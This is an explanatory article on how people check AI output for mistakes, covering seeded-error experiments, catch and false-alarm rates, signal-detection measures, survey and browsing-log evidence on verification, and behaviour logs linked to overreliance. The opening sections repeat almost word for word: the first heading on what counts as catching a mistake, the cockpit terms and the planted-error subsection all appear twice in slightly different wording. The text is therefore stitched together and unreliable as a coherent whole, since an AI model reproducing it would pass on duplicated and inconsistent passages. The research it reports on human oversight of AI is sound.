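# Which checking habits help people catch AI mistakes

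## What counts as catching an AI's mistake, and how is it measured?

People now use AI assistants at work to write code, draft replies to patients, prepare legal briefs and summarise reports. The output is usually right, but a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one. The user has to decide whether to rely on each output. Verification is any action a user takes to find out whether an AI output is right before relying on it.

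People mostly check AI output in four ways. Independent re-derivation means reaching an answer without the AI's and then comparing the two, as when an accountant totals a column before looking at the AI's total. Source checking means opening a cited source to see whether it supports the point, as a lawyer might do with a judgment cited in an AI-drafted brief. Programmers write tests, such as running an AI-written function on an input whose correct result they already know. In adversarial re-prompting, an analyst asks a chatbot to argue against its own conclusion or puts the same question to a second chatbot, which helps only if the new answer doesn't repeat the old mistake.

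Whether any of this works depends on what the person then does with the output. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects or changes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI output is wrong | Overreliance | Catch |
| AI output is right | Correct acceptance | False alarm |

The catch rate is the share of an AI's wrong outputs that a person rejects or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of its right outputs that the person rejects or changes. Suppose an AI drafts 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer fixes six of the wrong answers but changes nine of the 90 right ones. The catch rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

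### Terms from the cockpit

Much of the vocabulary is older than chatbots. By the 1990s, computers in airliners were calculating routes and diagnosing faults, and researchers began to ask how this affected the people supervising them. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the concept of automation bias in 1996. They described people using an aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*). In other words, people tend to give a machine's advice more weight than the other available evidence warrants. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested for this bias in pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have screens where older planes had dials (*Automation bias*).

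Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. A doctor makes the first by sending an AI-drafted message that gives the wrong dose, and the second by failing to notice that the draft leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found both kinds of error among novices and experts.

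### Planting the errors

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many mistakes there were. In ordinary work nobody knows this, because mistakes that everyone overlooks are never counted. Counting only the mistakes people found therefore makes the checkers look better than they are. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting mistakes, called seeded errors, in the output themselves.

Researchers start with material they have confirmed is correct. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) studies how people check the step-by-step working that a language model prints with its answer. The researchers took nine problems that the model had worked correctly in every format under study. They then put one error, either a wrong calculation or a false premise, into each of 42 versions of the working, and checked by hand that each had exactly one intended error.

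Instructing a model to make a mistake for people to catch can be unreliable. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a test their institute is developing as a commercial product, which measures how well job candidates work with AI. When they instructed the model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planned error. Their software now inserts the error after the model replies.

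Next, the experimenters mix the flawed outputs with correct ones, give them to participants as ordinary work, and record what each person accepts. To test whether a habit or tool makes a difference, they vary only that between groups and keep the errors the same.

In an early and very clean example from Skitka's report, eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave instructions that contradicted the instruments on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 0.18 of the same six for students without it. The aided students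 also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, so they caught about 35% of them. Yet they did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right much more often than it was wrong.

A planted error also lets researchers measure separately whether people check the AI's output and whether they catch the mistake. Reichenbach and colleagues had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The readings needed to verify a diagnosis stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers could record which ones each student opened. After five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eleven students followed it. Five of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a measure based only on clicks would have counted them as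 careful.

Biro and colleagues used the same design with current AI, planting errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. According to a summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

Planting errors gives researchers more control but can make a test less realistic. A planted error may read oddly, which makes it easier to spot. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark of AI systems that review scientific papers, researchers had a language model write contradictions into the papers and asked human raters to judge 50 of them. The raters found that 34% did not flow coherently from one sentence to the next, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. The mix of errors may also be unrealistic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), another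 test of AI reviewers, spread 100 planted errors evenly across categories, and its author acknowledges that real papers may contain more of the kinds that reviewers miss. Both benchmarks test AI reviewers, but the same problems apply equally when people do the checking.

How often the errors come up matters too, and here I would expect seeded studies to flatter people most.

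## What counts as catching an AI's mistake, and how is it measured?

People use AI assistants at work to write code, draft replies to patients, prepare legal briefs and summarise reports. The output is often right, but a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. Verification is any action a user takes to find out whether an AI output is right before relying on it.

Most verification in practice relies on four habits. The first is independent re-derivation, in which a person works out an answer without the AI's and then compares the two, as when an accountant totals a column before looking at the AI's total. The second is source checking, as when a lawyer opens a judgment cited in a drafted brief to see whether it supports the point. The third is testing, in which programmers, for instance, run an AI-written function on an input whose correct result they already know. The fourth is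 adversarial re-prompting, as when an analyst asks a chatbot to argue against its own conclusion or puts the same question to a second chatbot, which helps only if the new answer does not repeat the old mistake.

Whether any of this works depends on what the person then does with the output. There are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects or changes it |
|---|---|---|
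| AI output is wrong | Overreliance | Catch |
| AI output is right | Correct acceptance | False alarm |

The catch rate is the share of an AI's wrong outputs that a reviewer rejects or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes. Suppose an AI drafts 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer fixes 6 of the wrong answers but changes 9 of the 90 right ones. The catch rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

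### Terms from the cockpit

Much of the vocabulary is older than chatbots. By the 1990s, computers in airliners were calculating routes and detecting faults, and researchers began to ask how this affected the people monitoring them. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the concept of automation bias in 1996. It is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the other available evidence warrants. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, quotes their description of people using an aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Automation bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a test for it with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have screens where older planes had dials.

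*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, a doctor makes a commission error by sending an AI-drafted message with the wrong dose in it, and an omission error by failing to notice that the draft leaves out a dangerous drug interaction. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, found that novices and experts make both kinds of error.

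### Planting the errors

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing the total number of mistakes. In ordinary work nobody knows this total, because mistakes that everyone overlooks are never counted. A rate based only on the known mistakes therefore makes checkers look better than they are. Experimenters get around this by planting mistakes, called seeded errors, in the output.

Researchers start with material they have confirmed is correct and add errors to it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) examines how people check the step-by-step working that a language model prints with its answer. The researchers took nine problems with correct working, laid out in several formats, and put one error into each of 42 versions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise. They checked by hand that each version contained exactly one intended error.

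Asking a model to make a mistake for people to catch can fail. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe a test of how well people work with AI, which their institute is developing as a commercial product. When they instructed the model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, it refused, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planned error. Their software now inserts the error after the model has replied.

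Next, the experimenters mix the flawed outputs with correct ones, give them to participants as ordinary work, and record what each person accepts. To test whether a habit or tool makes a difference, they vary only that between groups and keep the errors the same.

Skitka's report contains a clear early example. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a target centred while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six that needed a response and gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted on six others. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average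 of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35% of them. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong.

A planted error also lets researchers tell whether people who checked the AI's work caught the mistake. Reichenbach and colleagues had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The readings behind each diagnosis stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, so the researchers could record which ones each student opened. After five or twenty correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eleven students followed it. Five of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a measure based only on clicks would have counted them as careful.

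Biro and colleagues used the same design with current AI, planting errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. According to a summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

Planting errors gives researchers control but makes the test less realistic. A planted error may read oddly and so be easier to spot. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, researchers had a language model write contradictions into the papers. Human raters judged 50 of them and found that 34% did not flow coherently from one sentence to the next, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. The mix of errors may also be unrealistic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), another test of AI reviewers, uses 100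 planted errors spread evenly across categories. Real papers may contain more of the kinds that reviewers miss, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Both benchmarks test AI checkers, but the same concerns apply to tests of human checkers.

Catch rates may also depend on how often errors occur, because people miss rare targets more than common ones, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and harmless. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and miss rates fell as cancerous cells became more common. These were medical images, not AI output, so the figure does not carry over to AI mistakes, but the pattern probably does.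 A study that plants an error in every second answer is likely to report a higher catch rate than the same people would achieve in a job where one answer in fifty is wrong.

Natural errors avoid these problems, but researchers can use them only where a trustworthy answer key exists. That excludes much office work, because its questions have no settled answers.

### Why a catch rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it

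Someone who rejects everything an AI produces will catch 100% of its mistakes, but will also reject all of its correct work. If a study reports only the catch rate, readers can't distinguish that person from an expert.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. They looked at cases where a person's first judgement and the AI's advice disagreed. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. But when the AI was right, they took its advice only 34% of the time. People mostly kept their first answer in both cases, so the 80% figure alone makes them look better at catching errors than they were.

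Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, pulls apart the two things that a catch rate mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the person calls something wrong, whatever its quality. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the theory to people who watch over AI, and Peh and colleagues use it to score their checking tasks. Sensitivity, written d′, is

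d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The bias, written c, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values. It is zero for someone with no lean either way and negative for someone quick to object.

Take two imaginary reviewers. One catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 20% of the sound statements. The other catches 95% and wrongly changes 48%. On catch rate the second wins easily, but both have a d′ of about 1.7. The second reviewer is no better at recognising a mistake, only more suspicious, with a c of about −0.8 against zero. Run the percentages from Berger and colleagues through the same formula and d′ comes to roughly 0.4, which is poor. (Their own paper labels things the other way round: a "hit" there means accepting correct advice.)

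More suspicion is sometimes justified. Peh and colleagues give a rule for how much evidence a person should want before objecting. It multiplies the odds that a statement is right by the ratio of what is at stake in a false alarm to what is at stake in a miss. If one statement in ten is wrong, the odds are nine to one that a given statement is right. With equal stakes, a reviewer should object only to something that looks at least nine times more like an error than a truth. If a miss matters nine times as much as a false alarm, the two factors cancel, and the reviewer should object to anything that looks even slightly more like an error. So a hospital pharmacist and a newsletter editor who are equally good at telling errors from truths ought to have different catch rates. To discourage both misses and false alarms, the test places true but surprising statements beside the planted errors and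 scores people for leaving the true ones alone.

Bias can also shift without a significant change in accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that the theme was present, so they made a different mix of errors.

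### What overall accuracy hides

Most studies of people working with AI report how often the person ends up right. That rate can stay the same while the person stops catching mistakes, as happened in a large dataset from July and August 2026.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items from eight datasets with answer keys. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, or whether an AI's last message was deceptive. Three raters judged each item without help, and three more judged it with each of two kinds of AI assistance. Each group's plurality vote counted as its answer. The models made the mistakes themselves; none were planted.

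Overall human accuracy breaks down as follows:

overall accuracy = p × q1 + (1 − p) × q0

Here p is the share of items the AI gets right, q1 is human accuracy on those items, and q0 is human accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong, where a human check can help.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, working alone, got 65.3% of the items right, so p is 0.653. Unassisted raters had a q0 of 0.367 and a q1 of about 0.762:

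0.653 × 0.762 + 0.347 × 0.367 = 0.625

"Top-N" assistance showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order. With it, q0 fell to 0.206 while q1 rose to about 0.835:

0.653 × 0.835 + 0.347 × 0.206 = 0.617

The raters' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But of the roughly 1,373 items that Sonnet got wrong, the number the raters got right fell from about 504 to about 283. They made up most of that loss on items where Sonnet was right.

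For the second kind of assistance, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into subtasks and answered the ones it was confident about, and raters reviewed those answers and did the rest. Human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions Gemini alone got wrong and rose by 11.5 points on questions it got right. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, so anyone judging by that figure would have called this assistant a success. In one dataset, raters' accuracy on unsafe robot plans dropped from 89.7% to 84.9% with this assistant and to 81.2% with Top-N, while accuracy on safe plans rose with both.

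The more accurate the AI is, the less overall accuracy reflects how often raters correct its mistakes. If p were 0.95 and the Top-N changes in q0 and q1 stayed the same, overall accuracy would rise by about six points, even though raters' corrections would fall by more than two-fifths.

q0 is an imperfect measure of how often people catch AI mistakes. The unassisted raters never saw an AI answer, so for them it only measures how often they were right where the model, asked separately, was wrong. Even for the assisted raters, "wrong" refers to the model's standalone answer, not the advice they saw. Shi and colleagues also call the comparison observational. They ran the three conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people to them at random, so some of the gap could come from differences between the participants. Each kind of assistance also used only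 one model, so the data cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

Panel size can also distort such comparisons. On one dataset, the unassisted panel averaged 7.26 answers per question because it included ratings from before the team built its platform, while the assisted panel averaged about 3.15. Larger panels vote more accurately, and the imbalance reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the team excluded the old ratings.

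## How often do people check AI output, and why do they skip it?

Experimenters tell participants to judge every answer, but at work people decide for themselves whether to check. Those who don't will catch only the mistakes that stand out on a first reading. Most users say in surveys that they check AI output, but click records suggest they rarely open a source.

### What people say

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample mirrored the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Seven in ten said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers also asked an open question about whether and how people check the results. Of the 890 people who gave usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes, including 13% who wrote that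 they "always" do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

A quarter said they compare the output with another source, often a search engine or a website. A few said they ask a second AI tool or someone who knows the subject. Eleven percent said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, which doesn't help them catch errors that look right.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 chatbot users, mostly students and mostly in computing or engineering. Two-thirds used a chatbot every day. Asked which kinds of output they always verify, 68.0% ticked facts, 51.6% numbers and 47.7% work-related output. Only 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. The question may have inflated the verification rates, because it offered a list to tick and supplied the word "always".

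The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries and asked those who had recently seen an AI-generated search answer how often they click its links. A third (33%) said always or often, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

### What people click

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied 900 US adults who had agreed to let software log the pages they visited in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of their visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in another 8%, compared with 15% on pages without a summary.

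The Reuters Institute's survey is hard to reconcile with Pew's tracking data, though the Institute calls the two broadly consistent. If a third of people clicked on even half of the AI answers they saw, and nobody else clicked, the overall rate would be about one in six, which is higher than Pew found.

The pattern is similar for chatbots. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, analysed desktop browsing by US households from October 2024 to July 2025. Households visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a recorded link out of it. Some ChatGPT sessions involved no web search and so may have offered no source to open, which would lower the 5.4% figure. The rate also varied with what else people were doing, reaching 13.6% when the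 household was mostly browsing sites for software developers.

People may open few references even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate answers from nine AI systems. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked on those only about 12% of the time. The sample is too small to show much about other people.

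### Why the surveys run higher

Much of the gap could arise because surveys measure how many people check, while browsing logs measure how many answers get checked. Someone who opens a link for one answer in fifty can truthfully say that they "sometimes" check. If everyone did that, 100% of people surveyed would say they sometimes check, and a log would show checks on 2% of answers.

A British survey fits this explanation. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. In the American records, about one in four ChatGPT households had followed at least one link in ten months. The countries and dates differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but people could be honestly reporting something they do very rarely.

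Faulty memory and vanity probably explain some of the rest. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) warns that people recall their clicking imperfectly and tend to give socially desirable answers. People remember an invented reference more easily than the forty answers they accepted that week without thinking. None of these studies compared people's claims with the same people's logs, so we can't tell from this evidence how much they exaggerate.

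Logs have the opposite problem because they miss some checks. Chapekis and colleagues could see only the next page a person visited. Someone who tested the summary with a new search, or who already knew the answer, would not be recorded as opening a source. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), an earlier account of the same data, the team collected at most three cited links per summary by re-running the searches in April, when Google may have cited different pages. Google objected to the method and called the set of searches unrepresentative, as PPC Land reported in *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. But even if the true rate were five times the logged rate, it would be only 5%.

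Some of the recorded clicks aren't checks either. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they click through always or often, against 20% of those who distrusted them. If people clicked mainly to test the answer, those who distrusted it would probably click more. Among chatbot users in the 2026 survey who click through to news sources, 44% said they do it to verify facts and 51% said they want further detail, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*.

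### When skipping makes sense

People in Kelley and colleagues' survey who don't check AI output gave sensible-sounding reasons: the task didn't matter much, the tool was usually right, and checking would use up the time the AI had saved. One respondent complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI".

Each of those reasons corresponds to a term in a simple rule of thumb. Check when

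chance of error × chance the check finds it × cost of the error > cost of checking

Suppose 2% of an AI's answers are wrong, a ten-minute check catches half of the errors, and each missed error takes five hours to fix. Checking 100 answers would take almost 17 hours and catch one error on average, saving five hours, so skipping the checks is the better choice. Checking would save time overall only if a missed error took more than about 17 hours to fix.

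The rule is also a reason to make checks quicker. If opening a link takes 30 seconds and finds half of the errors, it is worth doing even when an error wastes only five hours. An answer that isn't worth a ten-minute check may therefore still be worth a 30-second one. By the same reasoning, people probably lost nothing by leaving many of the links in the browsing logs unopened, because a wrong answer about an actor's age harms nobody.

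The rule leaves out false alarms, which can matter a great deal. Suppose the person in the five-hour example also reworks 5% of the right answers, at an hour each. That adds 0.98 × 0.05 × 60 minutes, or about 3 minutes per answer, which cancels the whole expected saving even before counting the time spent checking.

The hardest part in practice is estimating the chance of error, and output that looks finished may mislead people. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. About one in eight produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In those conversations, users were more likely to spell out their goal at the start (by 14.7 percentage points) but less likely to check facts (3.7 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points). The researchers suggest that people may think polished work doesn't need questioning.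 They also note that people may have tested the code or shown the draft to a colleague outside the conversation.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

As models improve, they make fewer errors, so each check becomes less valuable. People may also become less likely to catch the errors that remain, because the blood-cell experiment showed that people more often miss things that rarely appear (the prevalence effect).

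A perfectly alert reviewer would show the same pattern, so boredom need not explain it. By the rule from Peh and colleagues, a sensible reviewer demands stronger evidence before objecting when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 20% of sound answers when half of all answers are wrong. Suppose also that misses and false alarms are equally bad, that the reviewer's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays fixed, and that the reviewer always sets the best possible threshold for objecting. Under the standard signal-detection model, the catch rate drops to about 32% when one answer in ten is wrong, and to about 3% when one in a hundred is.

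Where a missed mistake does far more harm than a false alarm, keeping a low threshold for suspecting mistakes means putting up with many false alarms for each mistake caught, which is difficult to sustain for weeks.

Fewer errors would still get through with better models. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and people catch half of the errors, they miss five errors per 100 answers. If a newer model gets 1% wrong and people catch only a fifth of the errors, they miss fewer than one per 100 answers. But they also catch only one error per 500 answers, down from one per 20.

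Both changes raise the threshold in the rule of thumb. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5% and the detection rate from 50% to 25%, a ten-minute check saves more time than it takes only when an error would waste more than 133 hours. For most office documents, reading everything with equal care is therefore not worthwhile. Very quick checks still are, as are slow checks of the few outputs where a mistake would be disastrous.

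### Small differences in skill, large differences in habit

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, worked out a fuller version of the rule in a mathematical model that they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. A worker in the model chooses what share of tasks to hand to an AI and how much effort to spend checking its output. The net benefit of checking is

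(1 − p_a) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

The chance that the AI is wrong is 1 − p_a. The chance of detecting an error with effort s is φ(s), and C_v(s) is the cost of that effort. The term in square brackets replaces "cost of the error". In it, b + ℓ is how much better off the worker is if the task succeeds than if it fails, p_w is the chance that the worker gets the task right by redoing it, and C_w is the cost of redoing it. Finding an error is therefore worth less than the rule of thumb implies, because somebody still has to do the work. In the 50-hour example, if redoing the task takes ten hours and succeeds 90% of the time, the expected saving falls from 30 minutes to 21, which is still more than the ten minutes the check takes.

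The worker's best plan is always to do every task by hand, delegate every task without checking, or delegate every task and check the output. A mix is never better, because the payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is better still. So a tiny difference in ability can change which plan is best for a worker.

This is abrupt in the model's illustrative settings, where the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks and the worker at 75%. For a fast worker, with an efficiency of 0.8 out of 1, the best plan depends on verification reliability, which governs how quickly effort turns into detected errors. If reliability is 0.35, the best plan is to do everything by hand. At 0.36, it is to delegate everything, check it, and catch about 35% of the AI's errors. The success rate then falls from 75% to about 74%. The worker comes out slightly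 ahead because the job takes less effort, but the employer loses because success matters more to them. Success falls only within a narrow band of reliability, and workers with much higher reliability do better with the AI than without it.

In the model, employees skip checks because mistakes take up less of their own time than the firm's, not because they are lazy or biased. If an error would take five hours of an employee's time and 50 hours of the firm's, the employee is right to skip a ten-minute check that the firm would want done. Huang and colleagues show that rewarding visible checking makes workers more likely to check what they delegate.

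The sharpness of the jump depends on that straight line. When the researchers add a cost that grows faster as people delegate more, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the switch becomes gradual. The model also leaves out false alarms, and it is untested. Huang and colleagues fit its parameters to records from a study of chest X-rays, but present this as an illustration. Their example clinician got 17 of 38 cases fully right alone and 15 with the AI's output on hand, while taking about a third less time with the AI. The model describes this kind of trade of accuracy for time, but a difference of two cases is too small to prove anything.

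### When an answer is already on the screen

People consider checking an answer only if they have some doubt about it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that a ready-made answer can remove that doubt. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from an AI model that got these questions wrong almost every time, so good advice could not explain any change in their behaviour.

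In the first four experiments, people chose whether to see the AI's answer, and in the last it appeared automatically. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer, for example by writing "I don't know".

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
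|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, people with the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. The AI group answered more questions yet got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct, as well as supplying answers to questions people would have left blank.

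Financial incentives helped a little. People asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27 in experiment 3), and those with AI access answered more questions correctly (17% instead of 10%, 16% instead of 11%, and 14% instead of 7% in the three experiments). But they still hardly ever declined to answer. In the last experiment, people who saw the AI's advice lost about 6.5 cents per question on average, though they would have lost nothing by declining every question. Those without the advice nearly broke even.

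Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was bad, but the participants may have had good reason to expect better advice from a chatbot. The researchers did not test an AI that is usually right, which is what most people have at work. They also did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so the gains from the 10-cent stakes could reflect either more checking or less trust in the AI.

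## What do people who catch errors do differently?

The film-question experiments recorded people's answers, but not what they did between seeing the AI's advice and accepting it. Studying that requires recording people as they work on material with known errors, then comparing those who let the errors through with those who didn't. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, using a chatbot and three fairly ordinary tasks. They logged the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people and found five patterns associated with keeping or removing the chatbot's mistakes.

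### Three tasks and a misleading chatbot

The participants came from two universities and had an average age of 22. They worked on their own computers, with the task page on the left half of the screen and a chatbot built on GPT-4 on the right. They had 15 minutes per task, and the researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people would need the chatbot's help to finish.

One task was a quiz adapted from a NASA exercise with an expert answer key. Participants ranked 15 items by how much they would help someone stranded on the moon or in a desert. They did one scenario alone and the other with the chatbot, which gave a wrong ranking. For the moon, it put a portable heating unit first, a box of matches third and the oxygen tanks eighth. The experts put the oxygen first and the matches last, because the moon has no air to keep them burning.

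Participants also summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The researchers gave the chatbot 11 altered facts to include in its summary, such as that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of "particulates". Participants could not use search engines, so they could check the summary only against the article. In the last task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen and could look things up online. The chatbot had 20 false details to offer, including wrong admission prices and attractions that aren't in the city. In all three tasks, the researchers instructed the chatbot to stick to its errors and justify them if asked.

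Each person got an overreliance score for each task. For the summary and the trip plan, the score was the share of planted errors that ended up in the finished work. For the quiz, it was how much further the person's ranking was from the experts' ranking with the chatbot than without it.

These scores are rougher than a catch rate. Someone who wrote a very short itinerary would keep few of the false details and look vigilant without having checked any. In the quiz, someone who ranked the items badly on their own had less room to get worse, so they could look independent. The scores also don't count false alarms.

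### From clicks to patterns

Software cut each person's session into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second. A neural network compressed the actions in each window (scrolls, clicks, pastes, deletions, pauses of more than three seconds) into a list of 64 numbers, so that similar behaviour got similar numbers. A clustering algorithm then grouped windows with similar numbers.

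Each window was labelled with the person's overreliance score for that task. If most windows in a cluster came from people who had kept many errors, the behaviour in that cluster was associated with missing errors.

This produced 154 clusters. The researchers kept the 54 whose scores in one part of the data roughly matched their scores in a part set aside for testing. Of these, 36 had scores that did not differ significantly from everyone else's. The five patterns come mainly from the other 18, which had clearly high or low scores.

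The researchers named the patterns themselves. They read the 20 most typical sequences in each cluster, decided what the person had probably been doing, and compared their interpretation with what participants wrote about their own strategies. "Careful reading", for instance, is how they interpreted scrolling and pausing on the task page.

### Copying, returning and editing

When planning the trip, people with high overreliance scores typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute. They often pasted whole paragraphs and left them unchanged. People with low scores pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes typed over or deleted part of what they had pasted.

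Part of this difference comes from the scoring. Someone who pastes six paragraphs containing false prices will copy in more false prices than someone who pastes one, even if neither checks anything. Editing is therefore better evidence of care than pasting less often.

People who leave AI text unedited may still have checked it. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) analysed keystroke records from 1,447 sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from an older model, GPT-3. About 93% of the AI-written characters remained in the final text. But the suggestions were short, the writers chose which ones to accept, and they typically paused for 2.8 seconds after accepting one, about 19 times their usual gap between keystrokes. They may have kept the text because they had judged it and liked it. Programmers in a second dataset kept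 only 14% of accepted code suggestions unchanged. Neither dataset records which suggestions were wrong, so we can't tell from them whether people were right to keep the suggestions.

Davalos and Zhang also tested whether timing alone reveals how someone used AI. Their classifier identified simulated sessions of wholesale pasting almost perfectly, but it often confused ordinary AI-assisted work with work that used almost no AI. Timing logs can therefore reveal when someone pastes in an entire essay, but not when someone accepts one wrong sentence at a time.

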